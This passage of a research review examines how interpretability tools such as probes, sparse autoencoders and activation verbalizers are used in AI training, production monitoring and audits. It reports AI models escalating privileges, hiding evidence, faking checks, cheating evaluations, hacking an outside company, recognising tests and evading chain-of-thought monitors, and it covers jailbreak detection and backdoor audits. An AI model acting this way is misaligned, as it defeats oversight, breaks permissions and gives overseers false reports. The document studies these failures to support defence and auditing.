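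The example also assumes that training leaves B as accurate as it was. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the dispute, treats this as a separate problem. Two detectors may have the same blind spots, or they may degrade together when a developer trains against only one of them. The review would allow any signal as a training target, provided that some measure uncorrelated with it remains available for validation. It argues that probes meet this condition more easily than monitors of written reasoning do, because researchers can hold back probes from other layers or fit new ones afterwards. But it acknowledges that researchers still need to study how closely different probes are correlated.

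A developer could test the split with a planted-fault exercise like the one Amodei described. The developer would plant the fault in two versions of the model, one trained with internal signals and one without, and give them to auditors who did not know which version they had. If the auditors found the fault less often in the version trained with internal signals, that training would have made the audit less effective.

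McGrath proposes a similar standard in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. His first principle is "first, do no harm", and he says developers should not use these methods in frontier training until they know that people could audit the resulting model at least as well as one trained without them. He mentions serious auditing exercises as one way to find out. Balsam would not use the methods now to make a model less deceptive, and accepts that deception might have to remain off limits permanently. For now, both favour working on lower-stakes problems that researchers can measure carefully, such as hallucinations. Goodfire reports that its probes still detected hallucinations after training in which a frozen copy of the model supplied the rewards. That result is encouraging, but it does not test an independent set of tools.

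McGrath calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical, but his company has begun to offer the training method. In July 2026 it announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated the platform by reproducing the company's work on probe-based rewards.

### What developers have said

Amodei's footnote, in an essay on his own website, is the closest thing to a developer's public policy on activations. It is a recommendation that allows exceptions and research outside production.

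Companies have been clearer about a related signal, a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI accidentally let graders score this reasoning in some training runs. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it was less worried by the incidents than it might have been, but restated its aim of keeping chains of thought out of grading. Redwood Research reviewed that work and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

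Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed earlier, apparently because the company was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority.

These cases show that companies will give up a usable training signal to keep it reliable as a check, but sometimes train on it by accident. Such accidents seem less likely with activations, because a grader that reads text can be given the wrong part of a transcript by mistake, whereas someone has to build a reward based on activations deliberately. Gradual, indirect influence on training is harder to prevent. One of Anthropic's system cards describes large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. This monitoring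 does not break Amodei's first rule, but any change that staff make to the training because of what they see would make activations a somewhat less independent test of the model.

Activations may also become more valuable as a check. OpenAI's tests suggested that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could evade monitors of its chain of thought when instructed to. OpenAI concluded in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that it was important to develop ways to audit models using more than their chain of thought. According to a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, along with training schemes that make models easier to monitor without encouraging them to hide things. That leaves open whether OpenAI would ever use activations in those schemes.

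### Restraint and maturity

Developers may be leaving interpretability out of training today out of restraint or because the tools are immature. These explanations predict different behavior once the tools work well. If immaturity is the obstacle, developers should start using the tools in losses and rewards as they improve. If it is restraint, they should use better tools more for monitoring and audits but keep them out of training, since they would lose more if training made a reliable check unreliable. Nanda observes that it was easier to persuade people to protect chains of thought because they are easy to read and clearly useful. By that reasoning, developers should become more reluctant to train on activations as the tools improve.

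But better tools are also more tempting to train on. The critic who debated Nanda expects companies to adopt any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has shown that it damages the checks, and thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily look for the damage, but that they might also have to show that the damaged tool had been useful.

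The two explanations overlap if a tool must be robust to count as mature. Byrnes would drop his objection if the tools could withstand optimisation, and McGrath would proceed if audits still worked as well as before. Both would therefore accept using the tools in training once they passed a harder test than accuracy on a finished model. Forecasters who expect adoption once tools are "cheap and reliable" would need to include that test in their definition of reliable.

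Restraint also explains less of why developers currently don't use interpretability in training than it first appears to. Nanda sees little danger in training a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language, though he warns that training against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, might make deception harder to detect. Alibaba's penalty for unwanted Chinese is a product improvement like the ones Nanda considers low-risk. If training made the detector for Chinese unreliable, the developer could still check the output directly, and an auditor looking for deception would probably lose little. Developers who leave out signals like this one probably aren't doing so to protect a safety check.

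## Probes in deployed products

A company that runs a probe on a finished model is not training the model against the probe, so there is no concern that training will make the probe a less reliable check. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use probes this way to monitor what people ask of a model or what the model does. A language model could do the same monitoring, but the companies do not rely on one alone, in large part because of cost.

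### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Google DeepMind developed its probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model to refuse such requests does not work reliably enough, so companies also monitor the traffic. A second language model can do this, but one as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of each request. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

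Harmful requests about cyberattacks are hard for a monitor to detect because they look much like legitimate ones. A security student might ask how attackers exploited a software flaw to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and ordinary programming questions use many of the same words. The team trained its probes on harmful and harmless examples of both short prompts and conversations of several turns. It then tested them on kinds of prompt left out of training, including known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The team also built very long prompts by adding code repositories to requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

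The ordinary linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. It scores every token and averages the scores, so a long prompt dilutes a harmful passage. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each harmful token scores 8, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above zero. A 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 3.5. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 50 harmful tokens averages about −0.9995, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

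An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but harmless tokens can still outweigh harmful ones in a long prompt. In the example, the long prompt still averages about −0.95 even if each harmful token counts 100 times as much as a harmless one. In the tests, the attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks.

Taking the highest score in the prompt instead of an average solves the dilution problem but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens then has about a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, while a prompt of 900,000 has about a 59% chance. One of the team's "MultiMax" probes, which add up the highest scores from several scorers, caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

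For further experiments, the team chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, a run of ten harmful tokens in the example averages 8, while a run with one stray token that scores 8 among nine harmless ones averages −0.1 and is not flagged.

These are the results for the main designs and for two Gemini models the team prompted to act as judges. All figures are percentages. The overall error is a weighted average across all tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

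| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
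| MultiMax probe with 20 scorers | 0.0 | 82.14 | 38.52 | 38.14 |
| Highest average of ten tokens (chosen design) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.41 | 0.2 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. But activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. The chosen design had nearly the same overall error after training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to handle the range of prompts a product receives.

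The team also used AlphaEvolve for part of the design work. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best result the team thought possible. Its best designs also used the highest scores instead of averages. This kind of search reduces the need for scarce expertise, which is one of the obstacles the readiness view relies on.

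In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash does slightly better than one of their probes (2.04% against 2.50%, where lower is better), although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes roughly match a good language model on this task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Neither kind of detector withstands a determined attacker. The chosen probe missed 8.58% of plain short attacks and 42.46% of those disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain attacks and 20.65% of the disguised ones. The team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

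Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed probes that Google has successfully deployed in the versions of Gemini that people use. They thank a separate group at Google for adding the probes to the product. This is clear confirmation from the company itself that it has adopted probes, but they do not report which design runs in Gemini, how much traffic it covers or how often it is wrong in live use.

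### Probes as a first filter

An error rate that looks small in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in a product, because very few users are attackers. Suppose a monitor detects 93% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones, and that one session in 1,000 is bad. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad and 99,900 are harmless, so the monitor produces

0.93 × 100 = 93 true alarms

0.055 × 99,900 ≈ 5,495 false alarms

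Only 93 of 5,588 flags are correct, or about 1.7%. A company that blocked every flagged session would turn away 59 innocent users for each bad one.

A much lower false positive rate only partly solves the problem. Google's chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught about 91% of plain short attacks. At the same base rate, it would raise about 91 true alarms and 699 false ones, so about 12% of its flags would be correct. This is why Kramár and colleagues give so much weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

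The monitor in the example is still useful as a first filter, because it reduces 100,000 sessions to 5,588, few enough that a company can afford to run a language model on all of them. If this second model catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 84 true alarms and 55 false ones remain, so about 60% of the flags are now correct. The more expensive model processes less than 6% of the traffic. However, it misses nine of the bad sessions that the monitor flagged, and it can't catch any that the monitor missed.

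Google tested a version of this arrangement with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. With other thresholds, the combination still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Here too the margins of error overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

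The calculation also depends on whether the two detectors make different mistakes, because a second detector that shares the first one's errors adds expense but little accuracy. If the language model wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sessions that the probe wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, about 549 false alarms remain and only 13% of flags are correct.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic measured this overlap in its work on constitutional classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges according to a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a classifier therefore improved robustness and reduced the amount of computation needed. One plausible reason the errors are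 more independent is that two language models reading the same text make similar judgements, whereas the probe uses the monitored model's internal activations.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from a larger classifier, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of harm instead of a plain yes or no. A borderline exchange might get 0.6 and a blatant one 0.99, which gives the probe more information than labelling both harmful. With this method, a probe that is cheap to run can depend on someone having first built an expensive classifier.

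The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that none could look better simply by refusing more often. They then measured how many attacks got past each one. The best linear probe did nearly as well as the small classifiers that Anthropic used in its two-stage system, the larger of which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

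*Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends probes only cautiously, calling them potentially viable for the first stage of a multi-stage system. Booth reported in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that by November 2026 Anthropic was using probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

In September 2026, OpenAI was still describing activation monitoring as something it was investigating. On 29 October it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the system that monitors its own models inside the company. Probes form the first layer. A language model then reviews the flagged model's reasoning and tool use, an investigative agent can read the full transcript, and people respond to the most serious alerts. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models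 attempt unexpected actions during training* that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent.

Much of this work responds to an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this real incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

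These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the probes contributed. A replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because the developers already know what the monitor should detect. But OpenAI's design, like Google's, runs probes first and then switches to models that need more compute.

### Monitoring as a product

Companies that do not develop frontier models have also begun to buy probes. Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce and internet company, to detect personal information in the text that Rakuten's AI agents handle, so that Rakuten could filter it out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls this one of the first uses of sparse autoencoders with a production model.

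The successful probes at Rakuten read SAE entries instead of raw activations, whereas in the earlier comparisons ordinary probes usually matched or beat SAE probes. Rakuten's training examples were synthetic, while its test data came from real use. SAE probes performed much better than other probes despite this difference, and also did better on noisy text and on languages other than English. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped sparsity would bring this kind of gain but found the opposite when their test data differed from the training data, so the advantage may depend on the particular task or on how the synthetic text differs from the real text.

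Goodfire says the probe costs between 1/15 and 1/500 as much as an LLM judge and performs comparably. The probe also detected personal information far better than prompting the same model did. A small model's activations may therefore contain information that prompting doesn't reliably bring out, in which case a company could replace a large judge with a small model and a probe. These figures come from the seller and its customer, and the cost ratio depends on how large a judge the company would otherwise use.

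Speed matters to these customers too. The notes to a Latent Space interview with Goodfire staff describe probes that add almost no delay, and safety filters that act on single tokens while the model runs. A judge that reads complete answers can only stop an answer after the model has written it, or delay every answer until the check finishes.

In October 2026 Goodfire also began to offer monitoring through Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses. Selling through a host makes sense because a probe needs the model's activations, which only whoever runs the model has. A company that uses a closed model over the internet receives text, so it can use only a monitor that reads text. Outside suppliers can therefore sell probes mostly to businesses that run open models, unless the developers of closed models decide to buy them.

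The month before, Goodfire had published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026), which reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating by AI agents and that probes can detect it in real time. Low-cost monitors suit agents well, since one session may contain hours of reasoning and tool use that a language model would be expensive to read in full. The base-rate problem may be less severe here if agents cheat more often than users attack. If one session in 20 involved cheating, the 93% and 5.5% rates from the earlier example would make 47% of flags correct instead of 1.7%.

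### How far this supports a forecast about training

Monitoring is the best example so far of the readiness view. Researchers described linear probes in 2016, and ten years later three leading developers run probes on live systems. At Google, one clear obstacle was that the probes failed on long inputs. A better probe design solved most of that problem without a breakthrough in understanding the model's internals. On the ladder of adoption, probes for monitoring have reached at least the third rung at Google, and OpenAI's standing use of them fits the fourth. Counting Anthropic's use as well, they are not far from the fifth.

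The companies' reasons for adopting probes fit the forecast about training less well. They already wanted to monitor misuse or misbehaviour, and probes appeal to them mostly because they make monitoring cheaper. In Dung and Mai's terms, probes reduce the safety tax, but that doesn't mean they have become part of how Google builds models.

The low cost of probes would also help in training, where a developer has to grade many answers. Goodfire estimated a large saving from probe-based rewards, which suggests the same advantage. The events a probe has to detect would also be less rare in training, so a larger share of its flags would be correct. If a fifth of a model's factual claims were false, a probe with the same 93% detection rate and 5.5% false-positive rate would be right in about 81% of its flags. A developer could also adapt Google's arrangement by having a probe grade the clear cases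 and a language model grade the uncertain ones.

A probe needs to be more robust as a reward than in most monitoring, because training pushes the model toward answers that the probe overrates. The closest comparison in Google's tests is with disguised attacks, which were also written to get harmful requests through. On those attacks, the chosen probe's miss rate rose about fivefold, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose less than two and a half times. Training differs in many ways from writing a disguised prompt, so the numbers don't carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that a probe good enough for live traffic is good enough for a reward. In monitoring, later stages and sometimes people can also correct the probe's mistakes, whereas in training those mistakes affect the reward at every step.

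Probes are still used in training at a much smaller scale than in monitoring. Booth notes that Goodfire's technique, unveiled in November 2026, which uses probes to reward models for solving a task in the right way, has so far run only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. But monitoring could make larger trials easier. If OpenAI's probes read activations throughout its frontier reinforcement learning runs, the company has already built much of the software that Nanda expected developers to resist adding. The engineering work would then be less of a reason to leave probes out of the reward, and the decision would depend more on whether including them improves the model and how much it weakens them as an independent check.

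## Debugging and audits of released models

Debugging a model means finding out why something is wrong, whereas a monitor only has to flag the problem. A developer who knows the cause can change the data or the reward so that the next model lacks the fault. Reports of such work need to state what the developer found and with which tool, whether the model's text would have shown it anyway, and whether training changed as a result.

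### Two cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, in rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule while working as a coding agent and then hid what they had done. Anthropic examined two transcripts of this behavior with an SAE and an "activation verbalizer", a language model that describes activations in English. The SAE was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods.

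In the first transcript, the model needed to edit some files but lacked permission. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, by putting the code in a configuration file. SAE features for backdoors and malware were active as it wrote the plan. The model also designed the code to disable itself after running. In a code comment, the model explained this as a way to keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

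In the second case, the task barred the model from reading certain database records that contained the answer. A search it wrote for another purpose was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened the confidence interval, writing in its reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying SAE entries were active when the model wrote the search, but entries for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model found the answer by accident.

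A careful reader could have found both faults in the transcripts, because the model called its workaround "sneaky" and wrote out its reason for widening the interval. The internal evidence mainly adds information about intent, which could matter for the repair. A developer might penalise searching if the model looks for forbidden answers, but rewarding disclosure would make more sense if it finds one by accident and hides it. However, the entries may have been responding to the suspicious text the model was writing, so they are weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic reports that it did not see this behaviour in the final version, but its account of the two cases does not credit the SAE or the verbalizer with the improvement.

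A label can also lead developers to the wrong repair. Anthropic studied other cases in which Mythos Preview tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on, and found active entries for security risks and unsafe code. When Anthropic blocked those entries, the model became more aggressive, according to the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. The model had apparently been using them to recognise a risk and hold back, so penalising them in training might have made the fault worse.

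### Recognising a test

Internal tools are more useful when a model does not write down what the developer wants to know. For example, a model may not say that it recognises a safety test, and Apollo Research warned that such recognition can undermine tests based only on outputs. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in its automated tests of Mythos Preview, after removing transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies and graded the resulting descriptions. The descriptions showed no sign of recognition for 83.0% of replies, were ambiguous for 9.4%, and showed recognition for 7.6%. In most of the replies where they showed recognition, the model's text did not mention it.

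For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 replies from internal coding sessions. Only seven, or roughly 0.3%, showed signs of test recognition, so the verbalizer does not label everything a test. But the test scenarios were also much stranger than ordinary coding. In one, the model worked as a shopping assistant on a darknet market and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. Any reader might suspect a test there, and the verbalizer might report one because of the subject matter alone. Researchers could check this by giving the same transcripts to a language model that sees only the text and asking it whether each one looks like a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of false recognition could be higher in real deployments with higher stakes.

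Anthropic also built a probe from the difference in mean activations between prompts that mention a test and similar prompts that do not. It found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's judgements.

Steering provides better evidence because it shows an effect on behaviour. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed directions for recognising tests, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Directions from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

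The model's ordinary outputs would not have shown that its good scores depended partly on this recognition. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the recognition the steering removed, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher still. The newsletter says the definitive solution is to use less obvious tests, and that Anthropic wrote some. The finding affected how Anthropic tests its models and interprets the results, which is different from changing how it trains them.

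Anthropic now does this kind of work on successive models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with SAE features, with tools that describe activations in words, and with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that internal analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressions. Auditing with internal tools has therefore reached the fourth rung of the ladder at one developer.

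Anthropic also monitors activations during training. For Mythos Preview, it used SAE entries for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, according to *Section 4b*, another part of the third-party summary. In one training transcript, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used", apparently to fool an automatic check. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model expected to be graded, but Anthropic did not test whether that expectation affected its answer. A person could also have spotted the variable by reading the code.

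### OpenAI's misaligned answers

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers connected a diagnosis to a repair in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples to produce emergent misalignment, the effect McGrath hopes to predict, then used an SAE to compare activations before and after the fine-tuning. One SAE feature, which they called "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and helped predict whether a model would show it.

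The model's answers alone would have revealed the misbehaviour, but they would not have shown that one direction could account for so much of it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, and a developer can do that without an SAE. The researchers had also created the fault themselves, which makes the experiment a weaker guide to finding unknown faults in a released model.

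OpenAI measures a related problem in the written reasoning of its current flagship. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "verbalized metagaming" as reasoning in the chain of thought about how OpenAI will grade or reward the model. This measure misses anything the model does not write down, which is where Anthropic's internal tools could help most. In a revision of 9 September, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

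Developers also choose which investigations to publish. If a company investigates 50 faults with an SAE, learns something useful about five and publishes the best two, readers cannot distinguish it from a company that learned something useful about 40 and also published two. The Mythos Preview cases come without a count of failed attempts or a comparison with investigators who had only the transcripts. They show that internal tools can add detail, but not how often the tools do so or whether the detail is worth the work.

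### Tools that describe activations in words

Someone still has to interpret a list of active SAE entries. Activation oracles, which McGrath would reserve for testing, are meant to do this interpretation. A researcher copies an activation from the model under study into a second language model, asks a question such as what the text is about, and gets an answer in English. Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know the answers, for instance from texts labeled for sentiment or topic.

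Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a version that learns by reconstruction. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a second network, the reconstructor, turns that text alone into an activation ĥ. Training brings ĥ closer to h, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The text can still contain false statements, because a false detail doesn't change the reconstruction score if the reconstructor learns to ignore it.

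Anthropic uses the method in its tests before release. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the method indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated on 26% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons for caution. Like other language models, the interpreter tends to guess when it lacks the answer. It may miss misbehaviour that differs from the examples in its training. The easiest design uses the same model as interpreter and subject, which is a problem if the auditor suspects the subject of hiding something.

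Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether SAEs and activation oracles find anything that a search through stored examples would miss. Their system, HARP, does not train a new network. It uses about 3,900 documents to build a database of 26 million activations from the model under study, each stored with its surrounding text. Given a new activation a, an AI agent looks up similar ones, reads their texts and forms a hypothesis about a theme, such as music. It then averages the activations that fit the theme, scales the result to a direction u of length 1, and removes that direction:

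a' = a − u(u·a)

For a = (3, 2, 0) and u = (1, 0, 0), this gives a' = (0, 2, 0). The agent searches again with a', which may reveal a second theme that the first had hidden. An auditor can inspect the retrieved texts and directions, and so has less need to trust the agent's summary.

In tests on Gemma-2-9B, HARP described the main concepts in encyclopedia paragraphs and summaries of US legislation. An LLM judge scored its lists 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for coverage as those from the trained alternatives. The oracle repeated itself more, and 24% of its concepts for the legislation and 31% for the encyclopedia were near-duplicates. HARP also did better at getting fine-tuned models to reveal hidden information, which is closer to a real audit.

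HARP initially did badly on the legislation because its database contained few legal texts, so the team added some that did not overlap with the test. Being easy to extend is an advantage, but the SAE and the oracle received no comparable update. The comparison also covers just one publicly available oracle and one set of SAEs. It does show that these particular tools did not perform well enough to justify training them, even though HARP's agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model. An auditor with a good agent may therefore need access to activations but not an SAE.

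### How Astra repaired a small model

Agents can also work on weights directly. In a blog post of 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, using a method they call weight-space programming. Before the repair, the Qwen model tended to repeat itself when answering mathematics questions and reached the 32,768-token limit in 93% of cases. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, Inc. Russia reports.

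Astra had the weights, Python and a budget of 50 forward passes on practice problems. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, describes what it did. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 were adding to the residual stream. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of output weights in each block. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed

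2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights

or about 0.016% of the model. The method resembles steering, except that the change is permanent and needs no intervention while the model runs.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. These are the percentages for both studies with 50 forward passes:

| Test | Before Astra's edit | After Astra's edit | Before Claude's edit | After Claude's edit |
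|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 7.9 | 48.1 | 6.7 | 58.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8 | 67.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 | 22.2 | 54.2 |

The edits probably did not teach the model any mathematics. After Astra's edit, the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, so the share that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, more than the 40-point rise in the MATH-500 score. In both studies, similar attempts on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, gave no meaningful improvement.

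Claude cured the fault with edits that all acted at the model's output, whereas Astra had changed an internal direction. One of Claude's edits scaled down the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. Suppose two possible tokens have scores of 4 and 2. The probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. Halving both scores lowers it to 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The model then samples less likely tokens more often, which gives it more chances to leave a loop. Raising the sampling temperature, an ordinary setting on most language models, has the same effect.

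When Kundu tested this scaling on its own, it raised the MATH-500 score to 20.9–22.1% and produced nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. The other edits changed the model's scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends its reasoning. Many programs that run language models let an operator adjust the scores of individual tokens, so a developer might get much of this repair without changing the weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's gain also shrinks sharply under different sampling settings.

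Two quite different changes fixed the same fault, so a successful repair does not show that the agent has found the cause. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, also warns that an agent with unlimited forward passes could succeed through trial and error without reasoning about the weights. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not examine whether the same repair was possible without an agent. It also cites experiments in which agents edited image classifiers on request and reduced their accuracy by three to four percentage points.

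### Audits from weights alone

Takehi and colleagues suggested that agents might find hidden problems in a model without running it. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, tested this. They first repeated an experiment in which Astra reads a small network's weights and names the game the network plays. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in every run. Neither did better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they had not been guessing from general knowledge.

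Their success depended largely on the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. A person can see much the same thing in a simple heat map of those weights. On networks that the team itself trained for three games, Astra recovered where objects appear but mostly missed how the games work. It recognised Whac-A-Mole from the nine holes but thought the player hits a mole by stepping on it. Astra tended to miss what a model will do, which an auditor needs to know.

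For the audits, the team gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model writes gibberish whenever a certain trigger word appears. Astra could read files but not run code. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all ten runs. But that model had been trained separately from the clean one, so the two differed in many ways. When the team instead poisoned the clean model with a little extra training, Astra was right in seven of ten runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

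In a harder test, Astra had to tell a malicious adapter from a harmless one. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour. Two of the four adapters gave the model harmless personas, such as one that explained everything as if to a child, and the other two made it lie or run a scam. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases. If the cases were independent, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but they reuse the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. When a malicious adapter took effect only in response to a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

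Astra never identified a trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour. For the model poisoned by extra training, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had taught the model to stop early. An auditor could use such a result to decide which model to examine first, but not what to repair.

Giving the agent more access can help. In the MIT experiments, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two small models flattered its users. It succeeded on all three pairs of models once it could see which earlier words the models attended to on prompts it had written. In Kundu's experiments, Claude did the same task from weights in all six runs, but it was also given the models' vocabulary and token embeddings. Neither result shows how well an auditor would have done by chatting with the models, which ought to reveal flattery.

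Size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The language models in the MIT experiments are still thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that the ability probably emerged because Astra had learned from earlier experiments by human researchers.

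### Agents in place of experts

Agents could affect adoption even if they read weights no better than people do. A shortage of experts is one of the obstacles in the readiness view, and much of the work is repetitive. Goworek and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's newer tools produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes. Agents no better than a junior researcher could sort through this text.

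Goodfire is building a business on this idea. Its platform, Silico, includes an agent, which the company calls a "model neuroscientist", that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. Goodfire says the platform can identify problems such as undertraining, trace predictions to misleading patterns in the data, and help models learn more from the same amount of data or less. It also says it works with companies that train several kinds of foundation models. These are the seller's own claims, and the demonstration in which Silico reproduced Goodfire's work on probe-based rewards shows that the software can run a method the company already knew. Better evidence would be a customer's account of a fault that Silico found and its usual tests had missed, how the customer changed training in response, and how much the next model measurably improved.

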